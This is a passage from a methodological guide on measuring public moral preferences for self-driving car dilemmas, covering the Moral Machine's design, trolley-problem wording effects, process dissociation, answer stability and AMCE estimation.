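The Moral Machine used pictures instead of stories and relied on an algorithm to keep the attributes separate. The supplement by Awad and colleagues gives the algorithm's rules. The last column of the table excludes the one dilemma in each session that the algorithm composed completely at random.

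| Attribute | Rule | What the rule protects | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | One to five pets face the same number of humans | Species from differences in number | Whether several pets could outweigh one person |
| Gender | Each female character faces her male counterpart, such as a doctor facing a doctor | Gender from differences in age, fitness and occupation | Choices between groups of the same gender |
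| Age | Each character faces an older one of the same gender | Age from differences in gender | The effect of a given number of years |
| Fitness | Each character faces a less fit one of the same gender | Fitness from differences in gender | Whether people reward athletes or penalise large people |
| Social value | Each character faces one of lower assumed value | Social value from differences in number | The separate effects of occupation, pregnancy and crime |
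| Intervention | One option keeps the car on course and the other makes it swerve | The possibility of doing nothing | Choices between two swerves |
| Relation to the car | Passengers never face other passengers | The simplicity of a dilemma with one car | Crashes between two cars |
| Legality | Only pedestrians can cross legally or illegally | The realism of the scenario | Whether people would blame a passenger |

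Dilemmas that test any character attribute except number have groups of equal size on both sides. This prevents a preference for the larger group from being mistaken for a preference for children, for example, but it means that only the random dilemmas can set several elderly people against one child. About one dilemma in 13 is random, so only about 3 million of the 39.61 million decisions come from random dilemmas, while there are about 14 billion possible pairs of groups. An analyst would find very few examples of any particular pair.

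The age rule uses three levels (child, adult and elderly), but the analysis reduces them to "younger" and "older". A man therefore counts as younger when he faces an elderly man and as older when he faces a boy. A single dilemma can even have adults on both sides, with a girl and a man facing a woman and an elderly man. If every permitted pair of characters was equally likely, only a third of the pairs had a child facing an elderly person.

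Awad and colleagues accept that "young" can be read as "younger" here. Their main result is therefore about relative age, and they cannot assume it describes the choice between a child and a pensioner. They could select the dilemmas in which every pair is a child and an elderly person, then do the same for children against adults and adults against elderly people. This would show whether respondents favour youth at every age or mainly want to protect children.

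Fitness has the same structure, with large people at the bottom, ordinary adults in the middle and athletes at the top. The label "fitness" covers both the choice to spare an athlete over an ordinary man, which may come from admiration for athletes, and the choice to spare an ordinary man over a large one, which may come from bias against large people.

The "social value" attribute combined even more factors. The algorithm ranked homeless people and criminals lowest, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women highest. Sparing a doctor over a criminal could reflect respect for the profession, the expectation that the doctor will save lives, or a wish to punish crime. The algorithm also did not match characters by gender, so a scenario could require a choice between a woman and a male doctor.

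For the main analysis, Awad and colleagues narrowed the comparison to homeless people and executives, and called the attribute social status. This makes the label much clearer, although the comparison is now between two extremes. They report that including the other characters produced an effect of similar size, which is some reassurance about the estimate, but two different motives can produce effects of the same size.

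Only pedestrians could be breaking the law in these dilemmas, because passengers do not cross the road. Comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would therefore be unfair, so Awad and colleagues compared the two groups only in dilemmas without traffic signals. To estimate the effect of legality, they used only dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides, one group crossing legally and the other illegally. Neither comparison shows how people would treat a passenger who had told the car to speed.

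### Whether participants accept the stated facts

Even when a researcher keeps the text consistent, participants may imagine things the researcher can't control. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) compared two stories about saving five people by killing one. In the first, the participant is driving a truck and will knock a car with five people in it off a cliff unless they hit a passer-by. In the second, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent man over a cliff.

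In an experiment with 401 people, Shou and Song stated who would die and who would not under each option, but also asked participants how likely they thought each outcome was. Their regression results imply that participants, on average, gave the five about a 74% chance of survival if the truck hit the passer-by, but only about 40% if they did what the gangster wanted.

Participants who were more confident that the killing would save the five were also more likely to judge it morally better. They might have chosen first and then adjusted their beliefs to justify the choice. To check this, Shou and Song asked some participants to state the probabilities before choosing. They gave others a third option in which nobody died, so most of them had no killing to justify. The stated probabilities hardly changed.

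Among participants who had only the two original options, 70% to 77% favoured killing in the truck story, compared with 39% to 43% in the hostage story. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Shou and Song adjusted for beliefs about the outcomes. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, it remained significant after the same adjustment. Doubts about the outcome probably explain part of the difference, but these results do not show that they explain all of it.

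Shou, Olney and colleagues found similar doubts in a wider range of dilemmas in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (2020). They rewrote 18 commonly used stories so that each involved a choice to kill one person to save five, and analysed the answers of 84 participants. Only 13.6% of ratings were that the five would certainly survive if the participant chose to kill. The share who favoured killing ranged from 23% in a transplant story to 83% in a shipyard story, although the numbers of people were the same in every story.

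The average beliefs can be put into the calculation of extra deaths:

expected net lives saved = 5 × (s₁ − s₀) − (d₁ − d₀)

Here s is the chance that the five survive, assuming they live or die together, and d is the chance that the one person dies. The subscript is 1 if the agent acts and 0 if she does not. Using the stated facts, the formula gives four lives for both the switch and footbridge cases. Using participants' average beliefs, it gives about 2.5 lives for the switch and 1.4 for the footbridge. With those same beliefs, the ratio of expected lives saved to expected deaths caused is about 5.2 for the switch and 2.9 for the footbridge.

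Someone who doubts that a falling man can stop a trolley is responding to a different dilemma from the one the researcher wrote. A researcher who attributes the whole difference between the two cases to an aversion to pushing someone will overstate that effect. However, doubt is unlikely to be the only reason for participants' reluctance, because only 24% favoured pushing even though their own estimates implied that it would save more than one life on average.

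Part of the doubt may come from the word "will". People often use it for what they expect to happen, as when they say a battery will last an hour and a half. In a second study, with 272 participants, Shou and colleagues told one group that the outcomes "will" happen and another that the outcomes had a "100% chance" of happening. Support for killing was 4 to 14 percentage points higher with the "100%" wording in all seven dilemmas for which they list figures.

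Saying "100%" may have removed some uncertainty. As Shou and colleagues acknowledge, numbers may also encourage people to calculate, which could increase support for killing without changing what they believe. They did not ask these participants for probabilities, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

The Moral Machine represented death with a skull, whether the victim was a pedestrian or a passenger whose car hit a concrete barrier. Visitors may have assumed the passenger was more likely to survive, since cars have airbags. If they did, some of the preference for sparing pedestrians was a judgement about crash safety. The survey at the end of a session had no question about this assumption.

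### How fully to describe the options

Researchers can also change an attribute's apparent importance by describing one option more fully than the other. In the usual trolley text, participants read that hitting a switch will save five workmen and kill one, and then say whether hitting it is appropriate. The text doesn't state that doing nothing would save the one.

Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, gave 299 people either this partial description or a full one, which also stated who would live and who would die if the participant did nothing. Of the 160 people given the partial description, 43 (27%) chose to save the five, compared with 116 of the 139 (83%) given the full one. When the act was to push somebody, 10% chose to save the five with the partial description and 77% with the full one.

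This is a very large effect for a few sentences that look redundant. Kusev and colleagues argue that the full text removes uncertainty and makes the consequences of both options easier to grasp. They also defined saving the five as the rational choice, which assumes the utilitarian answer to the moral question.

However, the researchers changed the question along with the description. Participants who read the full text chose between sacrificing one workman to save five and sacrificing five workmen to save one. This wording leaves out the switch and the push, and makes doing nothing sound like a deliberate sacrifice. Someone who refuses to push a man off a bridge does not normally refuse "in order to save one workman". The new question may have changed the dilemma instead of just completing it.

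A comparison of two experiments by Shou and Song offers weak support for the same conclusion. The first experiment stated only who would die under each option, and the second also stated who would survive. Support for killing did not rise in the second, but the comparison is weak because the samples were different and the first text had already covered both options. Measuring the effect of full description properly would require four versions, pairing each of the two descriptions with each of the two questions.

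### Process dissociation

Even when every participant understands the story the same way, a willingness to kill one person to save five may reflect either concern for the five or indifference to killing. In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method from memory research, called process dissociation, to separate the two.

The method uses pairs of similar dilemmas. In one dilemma in each pair, the harm brings a benefit large enough to outweigh it, as when killing the young Adolf Hitler would prevent the Second World War. In the other, the benefit is too small, as when killing somebody would prevent a kidnapping for ransom. A person who judges by consequences should accept only the first killing, while a person who follows a rule against killing should reject both.

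Let U be the probability that a participant judges by consequences. When she does not, let D be the probability that she follows the rule against harm. If she does neither, she accepts the harm. The model then gives

share rejected when the benefit is too small = U + (1 − U) × D

share rejected when the benefit outweighs the harm = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U. Dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. Suppose a participant rejects 76% of the harms with too small a benefit and 43% of those with a large one. Her U is 0.33, and her D is 0.43 / 0.67, or about 0.64.

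These percentages are close to the averages that Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, obtained when they gave nine of the original pairs to 1,010 people. The averages concealed large differences between the pairs, as these four show:

| Pair | Rejected both harms | Accepted both harms | Accepted only the harm with the larger benefit |
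|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 23% | 9% | 67% |
| Torture | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| Hard times | 93% | 1% | 5% |
| Abortion | 5% | 74% | 20% |

The formulas give each pair equal weight, so rejecting an abortion counts as much as rejecting torture as evidence of a general rule against harm. Many participants probably recognised no rule against abortion. More than a quarter accepted torture even when it would only prevent a bombing that vandalised private property. Kunnari and colleagues doubt that so many people have no objection to torture, and suspect that some imagined a greater benefit than the designers intended.

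A person's answers to one dilemma also poorly predicted their answers to the others, with a median correlation of 0.06, ignoring sign. Kunnari and colleagues repeatedly split the pairs into two halves and compared participants' scores on each. Reliability averaged 0.30 for U and 0.33 for D, where 1 is perfect. A separate set of 12 dilemmas, most of them about killing to save others, scored 0.88 on a related measure of consistency. Participants rated those dilemmas on a seven-point scale instead of answering yes or no, which may account for some of the difference.

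Some of the evidence for the method was also an artifact of how its scores are calculated. Conway and Gawronski had found that U and D both correlated strongly with the traditional score, which is the share of harms a participant rejects when the benefit is large. They took this as a sign that the traditional score mixes two processes. Kunnari and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of random answers and found correlations of −0.71 for U and 0.68 for D. These correlations appear because all three scores are calculated from the same answers.

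Defenders of process dissociation have a reasonable case, which Kunnari and colleagues partly accept. The traditional score is ambiguous, and several studies have found the relationships the theory predicts, such as a higher U among people who do better on a test of careful reasoning. Averages over many participants can be informative even if each person's score is noisy, so the low reliabilities matter more for comparing individuals than groups.

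A predicted relationship can still have another cause. Careful readers might get a higher U only because they notice when the benefit is small. Kunnari and colleagues also cite Baron and Goodwin, who found that one dilemma seemed to produce a published effect of mental load in a related model. Averaging over more participants would not solve either problem.

Kunnari and colleagues concede that ten completely uniform dilemmas would amount to asking the same question ten times. The result might apply only to that question. The team needs stories that differ in setting but not in what the attribute means.

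### Building a consistent set

The team should first write down the unit for each attribute. For number, it could be "people who will die, including passengers, if the car takes this option". For age, it could be years, with exact ages given in the text instead of pictures. Every story should use exact numbers, the same kind of harm, and victims who would otherwise have lived.

Next, the team should vary one thing within each story. It could write six stories about a car in an emergency and prepare three versions of each, with 1 versus 3, 10 versus 12 and 10 versus 30 people. Software would show each participant every story once, in a version chosen at random, so that each pair of numbers appears equally often, on average, with each story. Age could vary at random in the same way, but the description of the road, the car's options and the wording of the question should stay fixed.

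After the last choice, participants should say how likely they thought each group was to die under each option. They could also say whether they thought anyone was at fault. Asking at the end keeps these questions from influencing the choices, although people may have forgotten some details by then.

Discarding everyone who doubted the stated outcomes could remove most of the data and bias the comparison. In the study by Shou and colleagues, keeping only the ratings in which participants were certain the five would survive would have discarded more than 86% of the ratings. If people find it harder to believe that a car will kill 30 pedestrians than 12, more of those who saw 10 v 30 will be excluded, and the remaining groups will no longer be comparable. The team should report the result for all participants first, then check how far their beliefs could explain it.

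Finally, the team should estimate the effect separately for each story. Suppose that replacing 10 v 12 with 10 v 30 makes participants 20 percentage points more likely to spare the larger group when the brakes fail, but only two points more likely on an icy bend. The average of 11 points would describe neither situation. The team should look for a difference between the stories that could explain the gap, such as how much control people think the car has on ice, and test that explanation in new stories. It should also recalculate the average leaving out one story at a time, to see whether a single story is producing the effect.

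## Choosing the question and checking that answers are stable

The team now has six stories about a car in an emergency, each in versions with 1 v 3, 10 v 12 and 10 v 30 people. It still has to decide what to ask participants. It could ask them to choose a group, rate an option or say what rule every car should follow. The answers may differ between these questions enough to change the advice the manufacturer gets.

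### Six ways to ask

The examples below use the dilemma in which the car kills three elderly pedestrians if it stays on course and one child if it swerves.

| Format | Example | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which group should the car spare? | Which side a person takes when she has to take one | Whether she cares much about the difference |
| Choice with an "equal" option | The three, the child, or no preference? | Whether she favours either side at all | Whether "no preference" is a principle, indifference or a way to avoid the question |
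| Rating | How wrong would it be to swerve, from 1 to 7? | How strongly she feels, and whether she thinks both options are wrong | Whether her 5 means the same as somebody else's |
| Acceptability | Is it acceptable for the car to swerve? | Whether she would permit the act | Which of two acceptable acts she prefers |
| Statement of action | Would you swerve? | What she expects of herself | Whether she thinks it right, or would really do it |
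| Policy question | Should cars be programmed to spare children over elderly people? | Whether she endorses a general rule | How much the rule should count against other rules |

A participant who thinks both options are acceptable can say so when asked about the acceptability of each, but a forced choice makes her pick one. So 70% of a sample could call swerving acceptable while only 40% choose it.

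Participants can also name an amount. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, people said how many civilians should be sacrificed in a war to save soldiers, so they could choose a compromise between none and all. This format would suit dividing a hospital budget better than choosing which of two lanes a car should take.

### The dispute over equal treatment

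The Moral Machine used forced choice. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format overstated public support for unequal treatment. They asked eight separate questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species.

Their main study analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples roughly representative of each country. They randomly assigned 1,129 participants to a version with two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

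Of the participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose to treat them equally did so. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few.

People might have liked the third option only because it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray checked this with 843 Americans by rewording it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the attribute. Still, 92.6% chose this option for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. For legality, however, 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

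Another 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car used only features of the situation, such as how many people it could save and whether it had to swerve. The other also used age, gender and status. The car that did not use these personal features received 89.9% of the vote.

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined choices might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Their point seems right, and it applies to any attribute that people would rather not act on.

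The platform's makers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), responded in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that the method can affect the result but defended theirs. Moral Machine users chose between whole accidents, so an analyst can estimate how much one attribute counts when it competes with others. Someone who answers eight policy questions one at a time never has to trade one value against another. She can say that cars should save more people and should spare the law-abiding, but her answers don't show whether she would save three people crossing against the light or one crossing legally.

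They also pointed out that users who objected to the use of age could have ignored it. If millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference about age. This is correct, but a minority who do consider age can still produce an average preference. Suppose 20% of users always spare the younger group and the other 80% ignore age, sparing the younger group half the time. The younger group then survives in 60% of dilemmas and the older group in 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

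The Moral Machine's age effect was well above 20 points. Unless its users were very different from Bigman and Gray's participants, many people who would endorse equal treatment if asked about policy must have let age influence their choices between accidents.

Bigman and Gray's own forced choice left less room for neutrality than the Moral Machine did, because respondents had to choose between killing men and killing women without other information, such as a traffic signal, on which to base the decision. Some of the 87.7% may have had only a slight preference, or may have recalled the convention of saving women and children first.

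Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the third option, which could equally have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", a much less appealing description. They note that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions in the second study, which used less flattering wording. But the two studies recruited different participants, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

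"Equally" is also ambiguous when the attribute is number. Treating one person and five people equally could mean giving each group the same chance of survival, or giving each person the same value, which favours the five. A team that offers this option should say what the car would do, for instance choose at random.

### The slider data

Awad and colleagues also published results from an optional page that users could visit after their 13 dilemmas, with a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could choose the midpoint to express a preference for equality. More than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, providing data from 585,531 users.

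| Attribute | Moral Machine choices | Policy questions with an equality option | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Strongly favoured the larger group | Equality was not the most common answer | Favoured more lives |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | About 80% for equality | Favoured the young |
| Legality | Strongly favoured the lawful | Equality most common in the first study; 53.1% for the lawful in the second | Favoured the lawful |
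| Status | Favoured higher status | 84.7% for ignoring it | Equality most common |
| Fitness | Weakly favoured the fit | 88.8% for ignoring it | Equality most common |
| Gender | Weakly favoured women | 97.9% for equality, 92.6% for ignoring it | Equality most common |

Awad and colleagues concede that the choices involving status may have revealed a bias that users would not want a car to act on. Answers on the sliders and answers to the policy questions differ most clearly on age.

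The sliders are weaker evidence than their sample size suggests. Each one started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made. A user who had spared several children would find the slider already on the baby's side and might move it only a little or not at all. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included only users who had moved the slider in question. But even these users started from a position that reflected their forced choices, and many may have wanted to appear consistent.

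Neither side's data refute the other's. Bigman and Gray's results are strong evidence against the claim that most people want a rule that favours women or the rich. They do not show that the Moral Machine recorded its users' choices wrongly, or that those users would have chosen differently between the same accidents. On age, it would help to randomly assign people to a policy question or to a slider that starts in the middle, before they judge any dilemmas. Whether a manufacturer should follow either kind of answer is a separate, moral question.

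### What is acceptable and what people would do

A small change in the wording of a yes-or-no question can change people's answers. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" about each of 15 moral dilemmas. On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would make it 51% of the time, so some were willing to do what they had called unacceptable. In nine practical problems with no moral content, the two questions gave the same result.

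Half the students read versions in which the number of people saved varied over four levels, from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands. The other half read versions in which the victim varied from a close relative to a stranger.

| Version | Acceptable | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest people saved | 35% | 47% |
| Most people saved | 50% | 63% |
| Victim is a close relative | 38% | 30% |
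| Victim is a stranger | 50% | 58% |

The captions of the original paper's two results tables appear to be swapped. A reader who trusts them will think that the number of people saved raised the "would do it" answers from 30% to 58%. The methods section's description of the versions and the regression results both support the arrangement above. The abstract also says that the number saved had no influence, but the results section reports a significant effect on both questions.

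Each step up in the number saved multiplied the odds of a yes (the share who say yes divided by the share who say no) by 1.19, both when students were asked whether the action was acceptable and when they were asked whether they would do it. Closeness to the victim had a larger effect on what students said they would do (odds ratio 1.49) than on what they found acceptable (1.17).

Either question might therefore serve if the team only wants to know how much support rises with the number saved, but the choice is crucial if it wants to know how many lives are enough to win over half the public. More than half the answers to "would you" were yes at the second-lowest number of people at stake, while "acceptable" reached 50% only when hundreds or thousands were at stake. Tassy and colleagues always asked about acceptability first, so the order of the questions could explain part of the gap.

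### Whose position, and how much time

A question about a car also puts the participant somewhere in the scene, even if only as an onlooker. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine. In all seven, participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In most, the researchers also varied how long participants had to answer.

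The dilemma in the first study involved one passenger and one pedestrian. Participants chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 22.8% of the time when they imagined being the pedestrian, 30.7% as observers and 32.4% as the passenger. Among participants given five seconds to answer, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds.

The time comparison may exaggerate the effect of time. The survey software did not enforce the limits, so Frank and colleagues excluded 198 of the 807 participants, including people who had 30 seconds but answered in under seven. If people who wanted to spare the pedestrian tended to decide quickly, these exclusions would have removed many of them from the slower group.

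The seventh study is better evidence because the software enforced the time limits and the researchers excluded nobody. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people judged 28 dilemmas from each of the three perspectives, making 10,752 decisions. When judging as observers, participants under time pressure sacrificed the pedestrians 38.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for those who had up to a minute. Among the people with more time, taking the passenger's perspective instead of the pedestrian's raised the figure by about 15 points, from 43.1% to 57.9%.

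Group size still strongly affected participants' choices. The odds of sacrificing the pedestrians were 2.24 times as high with two passengers as with one, and 4.59 times as high with four. Extra pedestrians lowered those odds to a similar degree. Each doubling of a group therefore roughly doubled the odds that participants would spare it. This fits Ryazanov and colleagues' finding that people respond more to the ratio between the group sizes than to the difference.

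Some of the smaller studies show how easily participants can misread a picture. Moving the only passenger from the front seat to the back multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 2.23, although the car drove itself and the picture had no steering wheel. Participants may have blamed the person in what looked like the driver's seat. In another study, participants seemed more inclined to spare a pedestrian who crossed at a red light. Frank and colleagues realised that participants could have mistaken the pedestrian's light for the car's. After they redrew the lights for the laboratory study, crossing on red multiplied the pedestrian's odds of being sacrificed by 3.63.

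### Rating, choosing and matching

Two logically equivalent ways of asking a question should produce the same pattern of judgements. Landy, Lemli and colleagues call this principle procedure invariance in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), and note that shoppers sometimes violate it. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues report similar violations in moral judgements across six studies with 719 participants in total.

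One study compared killing a person directly to save many others with killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save only a few. Participants who rated one act at a time rated the direct killing as worse, but when participants judged both acts together, they rated the indirect killing as worse.

The researchers also used a matching task, in which participants typically fill in a missing number that would make two options equally good. Suppose the direct killing saves 50 people and the indirect one saves five. A participant might say the indirect killing would have to save 30 to be as good as the direct one. Since it saves only five, her answer implies she prefers the direct killing. Participants favoured the direct killing more often in the matching task than when they chose between the acts or rated them. The difference also appeared when the same people did more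 than one of the tasks.

*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same kind of shift in three studies with 500 people. Participants compared a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. They gave more priority to effectiveness in matching than in choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after the other.

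Lemli and Landy offer two explanations. One is that a figure is hard to evaluate without another to compare it with, so people give it more weight when they see both options. The other is that people who have to supply a number pay more attention to numbers, while those who choose or rate rely more on qualities they can't easily count. If this also holds for dilemmas about cars, the weight people give to the number of victims will depend on whether the format makes them compare quantities. The Moral Machine showed both outcomes at once, so users may have given more weight to the number of victims than if they had judged each accident separately.

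Adding an option can also change how people choose between the existing ones. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) reports attraction effects in ethical decisions, where adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes that existing option more popular. An "equal" option is different because many people actually want it, but the team should still not assume that adding it leaves preferences between the other two unchanged.

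### Asking the same question again

People can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Boerstler and colleagues ran their kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in two versions, each with up to ten sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers designed three of these six to be easy and three to be controversial. They changed the left-right position of the patients and the order of their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

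They recruited 30 people for one version and 82 for the other, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. They measured stability on each repeated pair as the share of times a participant picked the patient she chose more often. Stability was at least 99% for every easy pair. In the larger version, it was between 86% and 88% for the controversial pairs, and only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six. The abstract says that people changed their answers to controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time, but the results for individual pairs suggest 10% to 14%.

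These rates sound low partly because of how the researchers defined stability. Nobody can score below 50% for stability, and someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. The rates also don't measure how often two answers from the same person would differ. For a controversial pair, the averages and spread of the scores in the larger version imply that this would happen roughly one time in five.

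Careless clicking probably doesn't explain the unstable answers. Participants in the larger version had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer on a controversial pair when they departed from their usual answer than when they gave it. Answers were less stable when a participant's other choices implied that she valued the two patients about equally. Some people may have been indifferent and picked either one. If so, their answers varied because they were forced to choose, even though they consistently considered the patients equal.

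Boerstler and colleagues then trained a statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 74% for models of different people. The gap is small, but the models were trained on few answers. Even when the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the predictions matched on only 88% to 89% of pairs.

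The participants were few and mostly American, and none of them was choosing between pedestrians. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research on sacrificial dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer about whether an agent should make the sacrifice.

Averaging over many people does not completely remove the problem. Suppose 80% of participants usually spare the larger group, and everybody gives their less usual answer 14% of the time. The survey will find that

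0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 71.6%

spare the larger group. Random changes pull the result towards 50%, so the preference looks weaker than it is. The bias matters most when the team compares attributes. If participants waver more over number than over age, number will seem less important relative to age than it really is.

### When the software chooses the questions

Some researchers reduce the number of questions through active learning, in which software chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers. The software picks the comparison that should reveal the most about her preferences, which is often one where it predicts she will be torn. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that people answer these close calls least consistently.

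In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated respondents to see how serious the problem is. They gave each respondent weights for 3 to 15 features and tried to recover those weights from up to 50 choices. They compared two active learning methods with picking questions at random.

Both methods beat random questions while preferences stayed fixed. The researchers then made respondents change their weights partway through, for example by starting to care about only one feature. With five features, the better method usually recovered and beat random questions again. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had relied on answers from before the change.

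The source of the inconsistency also mattered. The better method kept its advantage when a respondent had fixed weights but made slips, mostly in close calls. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the advantage disappeared in most settings unless the variation was small. Because these results come from simulations, we can't tell from them which kind of respondent is common. The Moral Machine had nine attributes, close to the number at which the methods performed poorly. A team running a study of similar size would be safer using random questions, at least until it has measured how often its participants change their minds.

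### Transitivity

The team may also want to rank several outcomes, which requires consistent answers across questions. Suppose a participant would rather spare one child than three elderly people, and three elderly people than two adults. If she would also rather spare the two adults than the child, her preferences form a cycle and no ranking can represent them. Preferences without such cycles are transitive. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, explains that researchers can describe preferences with a single scale of value only if the preferences are transitive and cover every pair of outcomes.

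One circle of answers is poor evidence that a person's preferences are intransitive. Suppose she has a clear ranking of three outcomes but answers each question against it with probability e. If her slips are independent, the probability of a circle is

e × (1 − e)

or about 12% when e is 14%. Somebody who answers completely at random produces a circle only 25% of the time, so an absence of circles isn't strong evidence of a ranking either.

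Researchers therefore ask each question many times and test the frequencies. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, criticised a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues for classifying people with an index that did not rest on a model of how they choose. They reanalysed its data with two established criteria:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time.
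- The random preference model: at any moment the person has a transitive ranking, but the ranking can change from one moment to the next.

The criteria can give conflicting results. Someone might rank the outcomes A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B a third of the time. She would then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

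In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests of this kind to the moral choices of 28 people. They describe their test as the first mathematically correct test of transitivity in moral preferences. They compared three models. The first assumes that a person has a single fixed ranking and answers with some noise. The second is the same but allows very little noise. The third assumes that the person's preferences are uncertain but always transitive.

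All 28 people's choices were consistent with both the fixed ranking plus noise and uncertain transitive preferences. The strict version performed poorly. A Bayesian comparison, which accounts for each model's flexibility, favoured uncertain transitive preferences.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to estimate weights, since it gives no sign that people's moral preferences are circular. But 28 people are too few to show that circular preferences are rare, and both successful models allow a lot of variation. Like the kidney study, the failure of the strict version suggests that a person's single answer to a hard question does not reliably predict her next answer to it.

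### Minimum checks

The team can't test every format, but it should use at least two and assign participants to them at random. For the car, these could be a forced choice between accidents and a question about which rule the car should follow, with an option to ignore the attribute. If the formats give different results, as they did on age, the team should report them separately instead of averaging them.

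A study should also repeat some dilemmas, preferably a week or so later, when participants are less likely to remember their answers. It should repeat easy dilemmas as well as hard ones, because a participant who changes her answer to an easy one may not be paying attention. Two sessions are more realistic than ten, since only 29 of the 82 people in the larger kidney study gave all the requested answers.

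The positions and order need to vary too. Each group of pedestrians should appear on the left for half the participants and on the right for the rest. Anyone who answers two kinds of question should get them in random order, which the students in Tassy and colleagues' study did not. When the software repeats a dilemma, it should swap the sides, so that a habit of clicking on the left shows up as a changed answer.

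The report should then give the rate of inconsistency for each dilemma and format, next to the main result. It should state whether the rate is the share of repeated pairs of answers that differed or the share of answers that departed from a person's usual choice. For the controversial kidney pairs, the rate is about 20% by the first definition and 12% to 14% by the second, using the same data.

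## Turning choices into comparable weights

The team now wants to reduce thousands of participants' choices to one weight per attribute, so that it can tell the manufacturer whether people care more about number or about age. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which "The Moral Machine experiment" reports for all nine of its attributes. Computing an AMCE takes little more than a subtraction, but its size depends on which groups the researchers compared as well as on what participants think.

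### How to calculate an AMCE

The analyst treats each of the two groups in a dilemma as one observation and scores it 1 if the participant spares it and 0 if not. Let c stand for everything else in the dilemma: the group's other attributes and all the attributes of the group it faces. The AMCE of moving an attribute from level 0 to level 1 is then

AMCE = Σ p(c) × [P(spared | level 1, c) − P(spared | level 0, c)]

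The sum covers every combination c, and p(c) is how often that combination occurs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE the same way, as an average over the joint distribution of the other attributes. The definition therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas, so two studies with different mixes estimate different quantities, even if both call them the AMCE.

Awad and colleagues list four assumptions behind their estimates:

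1. A participant answers a dilemma the same way whatever dilemmas came before it.
2. It makes no difference which group appears on the left and which on the right.
3. Software assigns the levels at random, and every combination the estimate covers has some chance of appearing.
4. Where the design rules out some combinations, the levels are still random once the analyst holds certain other attributes fixed.

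The researchers tested the first two assumptions by estimating the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session and for each side of the screen, and the effects hardly changed. For the third, they compared the proportions they had designed with those in the data. These are good checks on the averages, but they would miss the influence of an earlier dilemma that pushed some visitors one way and others the opposite way. The fourth assumption lets them restrict the comparison between passengers and pedestrians to dilemmas without traffic signals.

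If the levels are completely random, the formula reduces to

AMCE = share of level 1 groups spared − share of level 0 groups spared

Awad and colleagues calculated their figures with a linear regression, which gives the same answer. They weighted the data where some levels appeared more often than others, and adjusted their standard errors because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

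### The Moral Machine's results

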